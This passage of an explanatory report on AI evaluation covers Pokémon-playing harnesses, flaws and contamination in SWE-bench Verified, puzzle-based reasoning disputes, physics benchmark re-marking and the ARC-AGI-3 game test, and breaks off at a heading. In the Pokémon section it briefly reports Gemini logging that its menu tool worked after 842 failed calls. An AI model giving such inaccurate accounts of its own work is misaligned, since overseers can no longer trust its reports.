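Block was right that learning how a performance came about can change what we should conclude from it. In another of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius, and the moves are good, but they are no evidence that Jones is good at chess.

Something like Block's distinction exists in real networks. Gilestro cites a 2023 study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues watched a small network learn a kind of arithmetic. The network first memorised answers and later developed an algorithm. A test containing only the training sums could not have distinguished these two stages.

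Describing the mechanism behind an apparent ability isn't enough to show that the system lacks the ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for explaining an ability away. The mechanical explanation must be incompatible with the claim that the system has the ability, and it must be the better explanation.

The claim that Haiku had stored the answer to 36 + 59 meets the first condition, because a model that looked up the answer didn't work it out. It fails the second because it doesn't explain why suppressing one digit's features produces 98. The claim that Haiku only predicts the next word fails the first condition, because predicting the word after "36 + 59 =" is itself an arithmetic problem. This claim is also equally true whether the model is right or wrong, so it can't help anyone predict which sums the model will get right.

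Haiku's unfamiliar way of adding does not count against it either, for the reason Millière and Rathkopf gave. Block similarly wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent merely because they processed information differently from us. He thought that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, but that intelligence does not require any particular kind.

Gilestro goes further and argues that findings about mechanism have made it much harder to dismiss language models as mimics. If the models were only repeating surface patterns, researchers looking inside them should have found mostly memorised fragments. Instead they have found algorithms, and internal maps of things the models were never shown, such as the state of the board in a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. This is a strong reply to the claim that models contain nothing but word statistics.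 However, researchers publish the mechanisms they understand, and those may be more orderly than the rest.

These findings don't resolve every sceptical objection, as Gilestro acknowledges. A sceptic can accept them all and still hold that a model's words lack the connection to perception and action that gives human words their meaning, or that a model has no lasting goals of its own. Those objections matter more for some abilities than for others, and they have little bearing on whether a model can add.

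Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance which evidence would change their minds. Someone who thought Haiku's arithmetic was a trick confined to arithmetic questions could have predicted that altering the "6 plus 9" feature would not change the date Haiku gave for a journal volume. That prediction would have been wrong, because the date moved by exactly three years.

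## Pokémon (2025 to 2026): how much of the success came from the harness

A language model needs thousands of decisions over days or weeks to finish a Pokémon game. Nobody can trace that many decisions inside the model, so observers judge it by how far it gets in the game. Its progress also depends on the harness around it.

Pokémon Red and Blue are two nearly identical games from 1996. The player travels through towns, caves and mazes to win eight badges and then a final series of battles. Anthropic presented Red as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and its employee David Hershey streamed the model's attempts online. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, then began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Blue.

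| When | Model | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | A small part of the game in 35,000 actions |
| From May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished in 813 hours, then in 406 on a second run |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Finished |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Finished in 9,454 steps and 108 hours |
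| From February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps, then stuck for months |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished using only screenshots |
| September 2026 | Jev | Red | Finished in under a week, with coaching |

Claude's early runs mixed ingenuity with confusion. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes how Claude escaped from a cave called Mt. Moon by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to a nearby town. It then deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had got through.

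### Why the figures can't be compared

The models played different games, and their developers used different measures, such as hours or steps. The hours depend partly on how fast a company's servers respond, because these harnesses pause the game while they wait for the model's response. The number of steps depends on how much a model can do in each one. Walking twelve squares takes twelve steps if the model presses one button at a time, but only one if it can use a route-finding tool.

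*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which teams raced through the opening of a later game, Pokémon Emerald. The ranking depended on whether speed was measured in time or in steps. The winner took 40 minutes and 1,608 steps, while the fifth-place team took just over two hours but only 649 steps, the fewest of any team.

Gemini took half as long to finish Blue on its second run, but this result is also hard to interpret. Zhang had improved the harness between runs, and the second run used a newer version of the model than the one he had started with.

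### One turn of play

Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes his harness in enough detail to follow a single turn. Suppose Gemini's character is in a cave and needs to find the exit.

The harness takes a screenshot and draws a grid over it so that Gemini can refer to squares by their coordinates. It also reads the character's position, the state of the team and details of the map directly from the game's memory, and writes them out as text. It adds a text map that fills in as Gemini explores.

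A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so about every 100 actions the harness replaces the older messages with a summary. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini criticises the recent play and suggests what to do next. Its suggestions come from what it learned about the game in training and can be wrong.

Gemini then either names a button or calls a helper. The helper for this cave would be Pathfinder, another instance of Gemini instructed to work out a route step by step. The harness reads the button from the reply, presses it in the emulator (a program that imitates the original console), waits for the game to respond and repeats the process.

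Viewers who see a character walk to the exit can't tell whether the model recognised the exit in the picture or read its position in the text. Players had the same difficulty with the alien's hidden director.

### What Claude and Gemini received

The two harnesses in mid-2025 differed in almost every part.

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with coordinates, and colours marking where the character can walk | Screenshot with a grid |
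| Text from the game's memory | Location, walkable squares, state of the team | Position, state of the team, map details |
| Map of explored areas | None supplied | Text map that fills in during play |
| Finding a route | Tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Pathfinder, which can plan across explored areas beyond the screen |
| Long-term memory | Files of notes that Claude writes | Automatic summaries |
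| Helpers | A critic | A critic, Pathfinder and a specialist in boulder puzzles |

Gemini's map and Pathfinder gave it a large advantage in mazes. Claude's tool moved the character automatically, but Claude had to know roughly where it was going. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the streams as a benchmark, because the models had different tools and information.

### Changes during the Gemini run

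Zhang changed the harness while Gemini was playing its first game. On 14 April 2025, for example, he added Pathfinder, which let Gemini solve a maze that had been holding it up. He also added the boulder specialist for puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave. Gemini had only occasionally solved these puzzles without it.

He denied that this was cheating. In the version of his page quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), he said that his changes improved the model's general reasoning and that he gave no specific hints. By June, he acknowledged on his page that he had made one exception by telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He also said that Claude's developer had made similar refinements before the stream began, and that a map only substitutes for something people do naturally in their heads.

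This defence is only partly convincing. At one point Zhang also told Gemini to stay on a particular floor and solve its maze, though Gemini ignored the instruction. More importantly, even if the tools were general, Zhang decided which to add by watching Gemini fail and working out which ability was missing. A person playing alone has to work that out without help.

For the second run, Zhang kept the tools and prompts fixed and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini hopelessly stuck. The run showed that the system could finish without live help, but he had already fitted the harness to Blue. Later games are better evidence. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that from August 2025 the project replaced its specialists with general tools for writing code and creating helpers. Gemini used these to build its own route-finders and battle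 advisers and finished two more games, though people were still adjusting parts of the harness.

### Several models in one harness

An anonymous hobbyist compared Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 by running them in the same harness, and described the results in *Research Notes* (2025). The differences were much smaller than the public runs suggested. All three models usually failed to find the stairs in the first room, walking confidently to the bed or a potted plant instead. Gemini had slightly better vision, Claude was quicker to abandon a mistaken belief, and o3 made the best starts but once spent 800 actions mistaking something else for a Pokémon Center.

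Even in this same-harness comparison, the hobbyist adjusted the format of the information for each model. Gemini didn't reliably notice the screenshot unless the text came in one block, and o3 often ignored information in a format that suited Claude. An identical format would have looked stricter but handicapped two of the three models.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues made the comparison more formal by describing each system in terms of the information it receives, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback on its own decisions, and any extra training. They then ran five models in the same harness from the start of Emerald to the first badge. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always finished but took between about 6 and 21 hours, so a single run could have been very misleading.

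Karten, Grigsby and colleagues also varied the harness. Even models that succeeded in the Pokémon harness lost track of their progress in the game when run in popular programming harnesses such as Claude Code. Without a harness, leading models completed effectively 0% of the route. They concluded that models need a harness to make any progress.

Two months later, Karten, Zhang and colleagues got a very different result using what they call a minimalist harness. It gave the model the screen, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a generic prompt, but no stored memory or route-finding. They compared it with a harness that the model improves during play by writing its own instructions, tools and notes. The runs covered a longer stretch of Emerald, up to the third badge. The table gives typical results for three sizes of Gemini.

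| Model | Minimalist harness | Self-improving harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 13% at most, for as much money or more |

(The Flash figure in the last column is for runs that began with tools saved from an earlier run.)

The 0% and 98% results don't necessarily conflict. The minimalist harness still read its text map from the game's memory, the game waited for the model, and the models were newer. "Without a harness" and "with a minimal harness" can therefore describe very different tests.

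In this table, the model affected progress much more than the harness did. Changing from Flash-Lite to Pro raised completion by 78 points in the minimalist harness, while the better harness added only 2 points for Pro. But Pro had almost no room to improve, so the better harness helped mainly by cutting its cost by 40%. The extra machinery hindered Flash-Lite. A harness's effect depends on whether the model can use it, so an evaluator can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

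In a comparison on Pokémon Crystal that also kept the harness fixed, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 16,403 turns before getting one badge, and for much of that time it was stuck in a tower because of its own false assumptions. After trying everything else, Gemini 3 Pro stepped into a pit it had been avoiding and got through.

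### What each part contributed

None of these projects published ablations for every part of the harness. Karten, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the self-improving harness's advantage to its route-finding programs. Those programs' routes went from nearly 50% longer than the best possible to less than 10% longer. That is good evidence that the programs worked, but measuring how much of the advantage they account for would require a run without them. The models hardly ever used most of the other tools and notes they wrote.

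The closest thing to an ablation concerns the screenshots. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), which discusses Google's own report on the Gemini run, says the model played roughly as well without them. The text from the game's memory was enough. Gemini finished the game, but the run is therefore poor evidence that it could understand what was on the screen.

The hobbyist's trials were a rougher test of the other parts. Colouring the squares where the character could walk was essential, and a critic helped more often than it hurt. Permanent labels for places such as doors helped a little. Marking the squares the model had already visited did little until the prompt recommended a "depth-first search", which means exploring one branch of a maze to its end before trying another. Letting models draw their own text maps probably made them play worse.

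A harness can also cause failures. During one game, Gemini wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu, but the harness would run it only if the reply contained a particular code word. Gemini left the word out 842 times. Each time, the harness pressed "down" instead, and Gemini recorded that its tool was working. The destination was also missing from the menu. An evaluator could rightly blame both the harness for its fussy format and the model for not checking.

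### Poor eyesight or poor reasoning

A harness can hide a weakness, as the text map hid Gemini's poor vision. Without a harness, evaluators can underestimate a model's other abilities. A model that can't make out the blocky graphics of a 1990s game may fail even if it can plan well, just as a baby may be too clumsy to show what it knows about falling objects.

Claude's runs show how hard it is to tell these apart. Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), a post that Julian Bradshaw edited for a friend, says that Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switches and that Opus 4.7 won because it could. A viewer disagreed in the comments, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking square but dismissed it as decoration, and once deleted a useful note about it. That would be a failure of reasoning and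 memory.

Hershey had also changed the harness for Opus 4.7, adding tools to zoom in and to save screenshots. According to the post, these tools were probably not decisive, since the model could see the switches without zooming and Hershey had removed other aids, including the critic. But nobody ran Opus 4.6 in the new harness. Opus 4.7 was also lucky never to have a Pokémon that could dig its way out of caves, because earlier Claudes had repeatedly lost progress by escaping that way.

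With a saved game, evaluators could easily test whether Opus 4.6 failed the boulder puzzles because it couldn't find the switch. They could start Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at the first puzzle, in the same harness, and tell them which square is the switch in half of the attempts. If Opus 4.6 solved the puzzles as often as Opus 4.7 when told, the problem was finding the switch. If it still failed, better vision alone would not have been enough.

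By the time Fable 5 finished FireRed, a remake of Red, weak vision was no longer a serious obstacle. Anthropic said the model had only screenshots, with no maps or extra information. The blogger Qingze Hu repeated the experiment in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) and agreed that the result was real, but argued that vision did not fully explain it. The model also knew the game from its training, and wrote down the item name "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game showed it.

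Such knowledge helps a model, but it isn't a recorded solution. The three models in the hobbyist's harness all knew where to meet Professor Oak, yet they kept mistaking his assistant for him. To reduce the advantage, Hu tested the same model and harness in *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) on a fan-made game whose map the model couldn't recite. The model would still know how Pokémon battles work, which is why some benchmarks use games that nobody has seen before.

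Even Hu's harness wasn't neutral. It gave the model one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a way to press buttons. *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes how Hu reread the code and decided that the harness was still doing some of the model's work by telling it how to take notes.

A test with almost no help isn't necessarily the best one, though. People who use models for real work give them search engines, code and stored notes, so they need to know what the whole system can do. For them, Gemini's win on Blue is a real success, but they can't infer from it how Gemini would do with a harness that nobody had spent weeks fitting to the job.

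### What a report should disclose

The claim that a system finished a game is fairly easy to check. The claim that the model deserves the credit needs more evidence, and so does the claim that its harness held it back. A report should give:

- the exact game, any modifications, and where the run started and ended
- the model version and its settings, including any helper models
- everything the model received on each turn, separating what was on the screen from what came out of the game's memory
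- the prompts and tools, who wrote them, and whether they were written for this game
- a dated log of every change or hint during the run, with the reason for it
- hours, model calls, button presses and cost, and whether the game paused while the model was thinking
- every attempt, including abandoned ones, and how much the results varied
- results for another model in the same harness, and for the same model with less help

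Without the last item, readers can't divide the credit at all. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a win in which Jev chose from a list of options and a much larger model, Claude Opus 5, coached it past dead ends. The win could be due mostly to Jev, to whatever produced the list, or to the coach. Running Jev without the coach, and then replacing Jev with random choices from the same list, would start to show which contributed most.

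## SWE-bench Verified (2024 to 2026): a coding test that misled in both directions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs for AI models to fix, with an automatic check of whether each fix works. Its results seemed clearer than those of Pokémon runs, where people argue about who deserves the credit. For about eighteen months it was the standard measure of how well AI models could program. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had put the test together, stopped reporting its own scores and advised other companies to do the same. It did so because some of the answers had appeared in models' training data and the test was rejecting some correct fixes.

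### From bug report to verdict

SWE-bench Verified is a selection of tasks from a larger test, SWE-bench. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the larger test as having 2,294 tasks from 12 projects in the programming language Python. The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and each pairs a bug report with the fix that a person wrote for it.

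One task comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model gets a report that the login function needlessly queries the database when there is no username, along with a copy of Django's code from just before the fix. It has to find the right function among hundreds of files and write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The human programmer's patch made the function stop early if the username or password was missing.

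OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades a patch. The evaluator runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the Django task, such a test could call the function without a username and count the database queries. The other set passes both before and after the human's fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

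The tests came with the human's patch, so they sometimes check details that aren't in the bug report. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, to weed out those with this problem, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

By late 2024 the best systems were solving about 45% of the tasks, and by mid-2025 more than 70%. Progress then slowed, and the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its analysis of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

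### Correct fixes that failed

OpenAI's engineers examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One task, for example, was to make diagrams from the code checker Pylint show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The hidden tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function a different name would fail.

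In another 26, the tests checked for things the report didn't mention. One human patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The other seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems examined, which were hard. But even if the other 362 were perfect, the 82 bad problems would make up 16% of the test. A flawless programmer who failed all 82 would score about 84%, only about 3 points above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

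The audit also covered only problems a model failed. Engineers who study such problems will find tests that are too strict, but they are unlikely to find tests so lax that a wrong patch passes.

### Answers the models had seen

Some models passed tests that they should have failed. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's engineers considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

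This is contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid here because the projects, reports and fixes are all public. If the 31 tasks were among the 82 flawed ones, GPT-5.2 may have gained up to 6 points from contamination and lost up to 10 on the other 51 flawed tasks.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was given the number of the login task and part of its title, and it wrote out the human's fix, including the check for a missing password, which the title doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's number alone.

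These are selected examples, and OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 fixes each model could recite. GPT-5 could also see the answers while it asked the questions, though a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. A model that can recite a fix when questioned may still solve the task by reading the code. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence because the model recalled the information while it was working on the task.

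### Naming the file without seeing the code

One way to tell recall from skill is to withhold information a skilled solver would need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file contained the bug.

A model could name the right file without having seen the fix. Someone who had worked on Django for years could often do so, and about a quarter of the bug reports mention the file. Liang and colleagues therefore compared the benchmark with other sets of bug reports. The averages below come from the labels on their chart.

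| Source of the bug reports | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 64% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same 12 projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 50% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on the other projects, but the chart has one model at 56%.)

The gap remained when the researchers left out reports that contained file paths or import statements. On the remaining reports, o3 scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

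Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks and are biased towards the 12 projects. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. If models knew these projects unusually well, they should have scored higher on new reports from those projects than on reports from others, but the averages are the same. The large drop is from old reports to new ones. The reviewers' preference for clear reports might explain why Verified scores are a little higher than those on the rest of SWE-bench, but it can't explain that drop.

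In another experiment, the researchers gave models only the code before the lines the human had changed and had them continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one of the human's changes exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks. Some changes are short enough to guess, and the researchers did not run this experiment on newer tasks, so nobody knows how much of the 31.6% comes from memorization.

### The same bugs under different names

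Another approach is to keep the bug and disguise the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) consistently renamed a project's files, functions and other parts, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code within files and rewrote some code near the bug without changing what that code did. A model that understood the code should still be able to fix the bug.

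| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

(The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked answers.)

Rewording the reports made almost no difference. Of the four changes, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6 to 7 points on its own for the first three models. It also made them take more steps. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones to reach the same patch.

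The drop might only mean that the disguised tasks were harder, since a human would also work more slowly and make more mistakes in a version of Django with all the names changed. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 bugs newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the original names had helped on Verified because they were familiar.

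This is a good but small control. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 newer bugs. If the disguise had cut its success by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Familiar names inflated the results, but most successes did not depend on them, since the four models kept 75% to 92% of their original scores in the disguised code.

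### Changing the wording and the size

Mathematics tests had the same problem earlier. GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024, turned school maths problems into templates so that evaluators could change the names and numbers without changing the method. Models often did worse on the new versions.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) extends the idea. An evaluator chooses one rule, writes a program that generates problems obeying that rule at any size, and presents each problem in at least two equivalent ways. The paper counts a model as competent only if it solves every version at every size.

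Their rule is about order. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and must say whether one person is in front of another. The list covers 4 to 1,024 people. The second version rewords some statements, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", and reorders the list.

If a model gets both versions right in a fraction R of cases and exactly one right in a fraction U, its average accuracy is R + U/2, so it can have a respectable average and still be very inconsistent. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got the first version right 77.5% of the time but both versions right only 56.8% of the time. Averaged over all sizes, changing "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the first version from 93.1% to 70.9% but raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 81.4% to 86.2%. If an evaluator had tried only one pair of words, their ranking of the two models would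 have depended on which pair they chose.

Jiang and Zhai conclude that even strong models fail their condition. But most of the models in the main comparison had to answer with little or no written reasoning, and few people could sort 1,024 names in their heads. When GPT-5.4 could reason at length, its accuracy on problems of the same sizes was 99.9% on the first version and 99.4% on the second. It did worse in a separate test with 2,048 people, scoring 94% on one version and 65% on the other, but that test also changed how the problems were presented.

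Jiang and Zhai's condition is also much stricter than competence as Millière and Rathkopf use the word, meaning what a system can do under ideal conditions. A model fails the condition if it gets even one problem in a thousand wrong. Passing would not prove much about long chains of reasoning either, because the question is always about the people at the two ends of the line, so a model can answer by noticing that one of them is never behind anyone.

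### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Adjustable puzzles can also make a model look worse than it is. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

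The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the hardest ones they also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. In Jo and Wilson's terms, the slip probability was 100%, so these failures were not evidence about the models' ability.

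Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Fifteen disks would need about 328,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550, and the models were already failing there. Lawsen attributes those failures to the models stopping before they reached the limit, and one did write that it was stopping to avoid making the list too long.

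When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, several models wrote it correctly. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but a bigger problem is that the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

Small slips might explain some of the collapse. A solver who knew the method and got each move right 99% of the time would finish five disks 73% of the time but eight disks only 8% of the time. However, a steady rate of slips doesn't fit Apple's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve.

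Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They also repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which can be solved in far fewer ways.

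So Apple was wrong about large River Crossing puzzles but had found a real weakness in how models handle the Tower of Hanoi. Neither result supports a conclusion about reasoning in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs that takes just 11 moves, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles of that size easily, which looks more like a difference between two models than a limit on all of them.

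### When the answer key is wrong

Low scores on physics tests in 2026 turned out to have similar causes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on physicists' checks of six benchmarks. On the three that draw on public exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent mistakes and attributed four to the model. In one case, the marking program gave the model zero for answering P/(3√6) when the official answer was √6P/18, although the two are equal.

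Correcting the tests raised scores sharply, but some of the rises are weak evidence that faulty questions had lowered the scores. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But the physicists had checked only questions that the model had failed, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions, which could account for the whole rise. CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, gives better evidence. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

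*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. The agents could write and run code, and in one condition they could also search the web. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

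Astra's score was lower at first. When the researchers took its apparent mistakes back to the specialists, several turned out to be correct answers, and the subtle errors were in the specialists' own solutions. The one problem Astra missed, which no other model solved either, depends partly on reading the question's terms loosely.

The re-marking was one-sided, like OpenAI's audit. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have rechecked it. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once per condition. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so answers could have leaked. Even so, the calculations were new and their answers are very hard to guess, so Astra's 49 are strong evidence of skill.

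Memory helped here too. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems, many of which rely on formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the literature. A model that remembers a formula still has to solve the problem, unlike one that remembers a bug fix, and physicists also use formulas they remember.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known methods extend a known result. In their experience, current agents are much worse at choosing which problems are worth solving, though they did not measure this.

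### What replaced the test

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "flawed". *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes many successors that add other programming languages, screenshots, or longer and harder tasks. OpenAI recommended one of the harder ones, SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. OpenAI found some contamination in it, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

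SWE-rebench, the source of Chen and colleagues' 110 newer bugs, keeps adding recent ones that existing models can't have seen in training. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% on the 110 bugs and 46.8% on Verified. Memory of the Verified bugs may not explain the whole difference, because the newer bugs may also be harder. An evaluator could check by having engineers who know neither set fix a sample from both and recording how long each bug takes. If the model still did much worse on new bugs than on old ones that took the engineers equally long, memory would be the likely reason.

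## ARC-AGI-3 (2026): unseen games as a test of general ability

Testing a model on new bugs stops it from repeating old fixes, but AI companies train their models to fix bugs, so the type of task is still familiar. Game researchers have long used a stricter test, in which programs play games that the programmers have never seen.

In the General Game Playing competition, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2005, programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before they had to play it. Developers therefore couldn't rely on a strategy written for one particular game, such as chess. The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, also tested programs on unfamiliar games, using small arcade games. Programs got no written rules, but they could try out moves in a simulated copy of the game before choosing one. Many of the strongest entries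 in both competitions searched through simulated moves. That method works on a wide range of games, but it requires either the rules or a simulator.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough practice data or hand-written knowledge. Someone who plays Go reasonably well after one afternoon has learned more efficiently than a program that needed millions of games, even if the program plays better.

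The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test based on this definition. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, already had two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead.

### 135 games without instructions

A studio inside the foundation designed the 135 games by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Players need only very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects still exist when covered.

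Players are not told the rules or what they must do to win. A model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and which actions are available.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones. To keep out games that a player could win by luck, the foundation ran programs that chose actions at random. It allowed them at most one win in 10,000 tries at a level, though it was more lenient about first levels. It also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

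Anyone can play 25 of the games, which are the easiest and only demonstrate the format. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games. It doesn't publish these, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so they could leak. It guards the last 55 more tightly and uses them for a prize competition. The private games have little in common with the public ones, so preparing for the public games should help a developer little.

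Secret games prevent the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, as long as they stay secret. But secrecy also stops outsiders from inspecting the games for faults the way OpenAI's engineers inspected that benchmark's coding tasks.

### A container, some paint and a picture

The public game cd82 shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. The aim is to reproduce the picture. One key turns the container and another applies paint, and the direction the container faces determines which side gets the paint. A player has to discover what the keys do, guess that the picture is a target, and realise that they have to turn the container before painting.

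According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 completed all six levels. The other three completed no more than two, so the difficulty was mostly in figuring out how the game works.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the game cd82 in spring 2026. It had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and detected the paint by its sixth, but it never combined these observations. GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as one about sand or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours.

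### How the score works

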